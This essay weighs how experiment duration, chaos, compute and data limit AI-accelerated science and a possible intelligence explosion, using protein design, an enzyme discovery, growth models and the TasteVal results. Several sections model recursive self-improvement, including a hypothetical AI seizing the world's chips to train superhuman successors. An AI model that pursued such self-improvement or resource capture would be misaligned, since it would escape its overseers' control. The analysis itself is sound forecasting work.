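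A commenter on the LessWrong page for Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around these bottlenecks. Doing so would matter because, in the table, reducing $w$ from 20% to 1% raises the gain from about 5 times to about 50. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time.

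The formula describes a single line of research, but Amodei's forecast also relies on many lines running at once. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although 100 years in one is the same rate as 1,000 in ten. His reason is that experiments have a minimum duration and researchers must repeat them a minimum number of times. Suppose a treatment takes five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months and depending on the one before. Researchers could not finish those rounds in under 15 months, however much intelligence or money they had. In ten years, they could complete eight such series one after another, with thousands of others alongside.

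### Fewer rounds, shorter rounds and simulated rounds

Choosing better experiments, which is the aim of active learning, reduces the number of cycles. Each remaining cycle contains as much waiting as before, so $w$ is unchanged, but halving the number of cycles doubles the total gain. If waiting takes up 20% of the original cycle time and thinking is 100 times as fast, halving the cycles raises the gain from 4.8 to 9.6.

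Parallel trials also reduce the number of rounds, but they require more experiments in total. Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 1,024 narrow temperature ranges contains the point at which a reaction starts, and each test takes a week. A halving search takes 10 tests and 10 weeks. With 31 tests at once, the chemist can divide the ranges into 32 groups, and another 31 tests can divide the right group into its 32 individual ranges. That takes 62 tests but only two weeks. Finishing in one week takes 1,023 tests. A laboratory with plenty of equipment can therefore finish sooner, though never in less time than a single test takes. But parallel trials don't help if the researchers can't think of the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first.

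Trials can be shorter when a drug has a stronger effect. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because researchers need many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. By a standard rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a trial needs about $16/d^2$ patients, where $d$ is the average benefit divided by the typical variation between patients. A trial needs 1,600 patients per group when $d$ is 0.1, but 64 when $d$ is 0.5. Recruiting 64 people is much quicker, though a trial that measures five-year survival still lasts five years. Amodei notes that the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months and thinks two months would have been possible.

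Simulation reduces $w$ directly, because it turns waiting into computation. If simulations replaced half of the waiting in a cycle that was 20% waiting, and ran as fast as the rest of the AI's work, the gain would rise from 4.8 to 9.2. Kelly objects that researchers must test a simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's speed. The objection is decisive for a simulation of something nobody has measured, since computing can't supply the missing facts. It is weaker once a simulator has passed its tests, because researchers can then use it for many questions without repeating all the tests.

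### Laboratories with AI designers

Anthropic's work on protein design shows how waiting for experiments takes up most of the time once thinking gets faster. A *binder* is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing one from scratch has historically taken engineers months per target. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described how two of the company's models designed binders for 15 targets with little human help after the first prompt. Over 20% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that the company says is typical. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports at least one success for 14 of the targets.

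Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so the result is more credible than if the company had checked it itself. As The Next Web points out, making and testing proteins still takes weeks, whatever the software. Suppose design used to take 12 weeks and testing takes four, so that $w$ is 25%. If an AI designs 100 times as fast, the cycle falls from 16 weeks to just over four. The whole cycle is then only 3.9 times as fast, and testing takes up 97% of it.

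A higher success rate makes researchers less likely to need a second batch of tests, though each batch takes just as long. If each design has an independent 12.5% chance of working, a researcher needs 23 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 20%, 14 are enough. The spread from 0% to 90% shows that designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so a hard target could require many more designs than these figures suggest.

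Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing firms, describes the next step as a loop in which an AI designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory measures them, and the AI learns from the results. The company sells such tests, so it has an interest in this forecast. Robots can work at night and reduce queues and manual handling, but they can't make cells grow faster. If a round takes ten days, four for growth and six for queues and handling, cutting the six days to one would shorten the round to five days, but further automation couldn't shorten it to less than four.

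Some of the time that looks like waiting is spent on analysis and coordination. Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune, in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), that AI agents could take over this work, which slows laboratories down, as well as experimental tasks. In the formula, this work belongs to the part that an AI can speed up, so a measurement of $w$ that counted every day without a new result as waiting would be too high.

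### The enzyme that Claude found in public data

Researchers might also find answers in data they already have, without a new experiment. For such a question, $w$ is close to zero until someone has to test the answer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that biologists' manual methods can't keep pace with the data their field now produces. In September the company presented what it considered an example in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

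*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to look through public databases for interesting ones that nobody had characterised. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, using some 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One copy noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. It recognised that the pattern resembled CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

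Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the same search would take an expert weeks or months. If it would take six weeks, Claude was 48 times as fast. But human scientists did all the laboratory work. If that work took six weeks, Claude made the whole project only about twice as fast.

Claude's contribution was also narrower than discovering an enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. According to Anthropic, Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array of repeats beside it and an additional protein. The company's experiments showed that the array produces a series of distinct short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no outside scientists had reviewed the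 preprint when Anthropic announced the finding. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train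 later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

If Anthropic is right, Claude found something unpublished in public data, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude may have been recalling an expert's conclusion, and the case is poor evidence of what it can discover by itself. Researchers could test this by repeating the search with another company's model that was trained before the announcement and without access to Mestre's drafts. If that model found the same array, Claude probably didn't need the drafts. A failure would prove little, since the model might just be worse at biology.

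Whoever is right, the case supports the claim that existing data contain unused information. Mestre says his group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found. The evidence for the RNAs was therefore available for years before anyone published the connection. But the data were not enough to show what the system is for. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes Anthropic as trying to work that out in its laboratory, where the speed of the experiments again limits progress.

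### Chaos and the limits of better measurement

Some predictions are out of reach even for someone who thinks fast and measures carefully. A system is *chaotic* if small errors in an observer's knowledge of it grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos prevents any intelligence from being much better than people at some tasks. Simulations predict the weather well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

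Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial error is $e$ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$, it stays useful for

$$t = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

Measuring ten times as precisely extends the forecast by $2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ days. A thousand times the precision extends it by about 20 days, and an extra year would take about $10^{55}$ times the precision. Quantum mechanics rules out that much precision, so even a perfect reasoner with perfect instruments couldn't forecast that far ahead.

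Chaotic systems can still have predictable features. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Copenhagen on a given day next July, but past records give a good estimate of how many days in July will be wet. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, but they point out that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable. They say it is unknown whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

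A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* at LessWrong replied that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans to solve problems, not for predictions of the unpredictable, and that it would come up with plans that don't depend on such predictions. For example, a city can build a flood barrier without knowing the date of the next storm.

Control can also succeed where prediction fails, because a controller can correct errors before they grow. Suppose an error doubles every second. An initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten seconds, which makes a forecast useless. But a controller that measures the system to within 0.001 every second, and corrects it each time, keeps the error below about 0.002. People do something similar when they balance a broom on one hand, even though they can't predict where it will be in a minute.

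This reply weakens the argument from chaos more than the argument from experiments. The controller still needs a steady supply of observations. Each time the error doubles, the controller has twice as many cases to tell apart, so it needs at least one new bit per second to keep up. It also needs enough force to make the corrections, and nobody has enough to control the weather over an ocean.

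## What the limits imply for estimates of AI growth

Most experiments in AI research are training runs, which train a model with some change to its data or method and measure the result. They don't have to wait for cells to grow, as many biology experiments do, so if faster thinking can greatly speed up any experimental field, AI research is a good candidate. The gains could also compound, because better AI systems would be better AI researchers. But experiments take computing power, or *compute*, and faster thinking doesn't automatically supply more of it.

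### Delays and costs in AI research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use *intelligence explosion* to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

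Software progress has delays too. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. A large training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed such a run and doubled the speed of research, research could become at most 16 times as fast in a year, however quickly the models worked. Companies can reduce this delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs.

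Experiments also use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of its public models and the other 90% for experiments.

### The growth model

The standard model of research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt it to AI:

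$$\dot A = \theta\,A^{\phi}\,F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, or how much they achieve with a given amount of compute, and $\dot A$ is how fast it improves. $K$ is the compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines them into research effort. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times the effort makes progress only ten times as fast.

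The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. If it is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more effort than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Feedback enters through $L$. Once AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows roughly in proportion to $A$. Ignoring experiments for now, progress then accelerates if

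$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

Suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes a year and $\lambda$ is 1. If $\phi$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. If $\phi$ is −0.25, then $r$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 25 years.

Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, all with wide ranges. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all AI research, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. Their calculation assumes that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

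### Whether labour can replace experiments

The effect of extra labour depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If labour and experiments have equal weight, then

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

except at $\sigma = 1$, where the formula becomes $F = \sqrt{KL}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it simplifies to

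$$F = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2K} + \frac{1}{2L}}$$

Suppose $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so $F$ is also 1. If labour grows without limit while experiments stay fixed, the second fraction in the denominator shrinks to zero and $F$ approaches 2. The table shows how much research effort rises with extra labour at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
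|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The possible gain also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as the earlier one for research delays, except that the weight on compute replaces the share of time spent waiting. If compute has a weight of only 10%, unlimited labour can raise effort tenfold.

With $\phi = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and equal weights, the elasticity alone determines whether progress accelerates. At an elasticity of 2, growth speeds up without limit. At 1, it settles at a steady percentage rate. At 0.5, research effort reaches its ceiling and growth then slows. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion with fixed compute requires $\phi > 1$. They find that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion without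 AI.

A ceiling on effort could still allow a large temporary speed-up. If more labour could raise effort tenfold before experiments became the bottleneck, several years of progress might happen in one year.

### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58. When they assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds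 nothing without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models need 1,000 times as much of it as before. A company that buys 1,000 times as much compute per researcher seems to be replacing labour with cheaper compute. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many per researcher as before, so by that measure it seems unable to replace experiments with labour.

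The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements therefore matter mostly at large scale, so small experiments could easily miss them.

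The data are too limited to settle the question. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of compute going to experiments, implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error in this ratio would have little effect, but if the ratio changed over the years, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

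Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute to see how much each contributes. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Yudkowsky's case and Cannell's reply

Yudkowsky's argument about data suggests a way around the bottleneck. An AI that learned ten times as much from each experiment would in effect have ten times the compute for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling on research effort would rise from 2 to 20. Yudkowsky thinks large gains of this kind are possible because he believes people use their observations very inefficiently and that the human brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as it could be. His example is AlphaZero,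 which surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of self-play.

In 2023, Jacob Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that AlphaZero won by playing far more games than any person could, not by learning more from each one. The figures for chess support this. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played 44 million. It could play that many because a board game takes little computation to simulate, whereas an AI trying to find out how a large training run will turn out may have to carry out the run itself.

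Cannell's main argument is against a jump to vastly superhuman ability within days or weeks. He argues that an AI would have to design a better learner and then train it to become much more capable. He estimated that training a human-level system takes between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, and that each level above human takes ten times as many as the one before. When he wrote, all the high-end AI chips in the world could together perform about $10^{26}$ operations a day. At his higher estimate, even an AI that controlled all of them would need over a week to train a system one level above human. At the lower estimate, it could reach two levels above human in little more than a day, and Cannell allows for perhaps three in a week. He thought it unlikely that an AI could get hold of so many chips.

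A sudden leap in software could avoid this limit, but Cannell doubts one is available. Evolution explored designs for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years, and he says human researchers arrived at similar solutions. He also thinks each further year of smooth progress makes it less likely that a vastly better design remains undiscovered.

The growth in chips has since weakened the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about 35 times larger after three years. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. But the record of algorithmic progress fits Cannell's expectation that progress would be smooth. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold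 a year. Cannell's case is therefore strong against a jump within a week but much weaker against the kind of acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, which takes a year or two.

### Measuring how well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much progress AI systems make with a fixed amount of experimental compute. Each of its eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, came with 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

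The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model would need 10 hours of chip time to reach a score that took an expert 23 hours. In the example with a ceiling of 2, this gain in efficiency would raise the ceiling to 4.6.

The efficiency of leading models doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models have mostly become faster at reaching good solutions, while their best solutions have improved more slowly.

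Part of this efficiency may come from predicting results, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can save the compute needed to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation would allow.

These tasks were easier than much real AI research because the scoring was quick and clear. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 model-written solutions they classified contained a component new to the published literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either. The test also set the problems in advance. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate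 difficulty, which a better verifier doesn't remove.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI was improving research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their condition is a product of three factors:

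$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra effort per index point} \times \text{index points from better algorithms} > 1$$

The first factor is set at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of points the index rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

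Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the actual productivity gain was no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. At that rate, every point gained eventually leads to a little over half a point more, so the feedback speeds up progress but shrinks with each round. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also think the gain per point is rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could still come soon.

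The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold improvement a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

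Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation: the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the company says this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic weighted types of task by the staff time spent on them and used its own models to make the ratings. If AI did that 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the rest, but a high share of automated work doesn't by itself show that research has become much faster.

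Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, gives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and each chip must do more research work as algorithms improve. Both are necessary. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks become the bottleneck, and if the chips can't support more AI researchers, automating further tasks only spreads the existing AI researchers across more tasks.

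By Tadepalli's central estimates, both conditions hold, the second only narrowly. Each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration requires more than 2. Across 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

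The estimate for automation is based on the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. It is uncertain because it assumes that a system able to do long tasks can also do every shorter one, which may not hold for short tasks that require unusual judgement.

### Forecasts that include experiments or data

Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and for training new models. Including these limits would probably lower the 49%, because they could stop an acceleration even when both conditions hold. Cunningham and colleagues include experiments and data in their theory, but their calibration gives no date. It also has no separate estimate for data, because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

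Data could matter a great deal, because developers may soon have used all the suitable public text. Researchers disagree about how much improved algorithms can help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models make better use of the data they have, and an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most of this progress comes from better data. If Millidge is right, an AI that improves only the training code will run short of the better data that produced most past gains.

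AI research, like programming and mathematics, has many quick tests that models can practise on, but most other fields don't. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked tasks before it does so more broadly. This acceleration could end quickly if AI improves only some parts of the training process. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already half as efficient as it could be, perfecting it can only double its speed.

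The AI Futures Model, a published forecast of AI progress, includes an assumption about how much researchers gain from a given amount of experimental compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to cause runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency will keep improving as fast in the largest AI projects as it has on tasks that use one chip and have quick, reliable scores.
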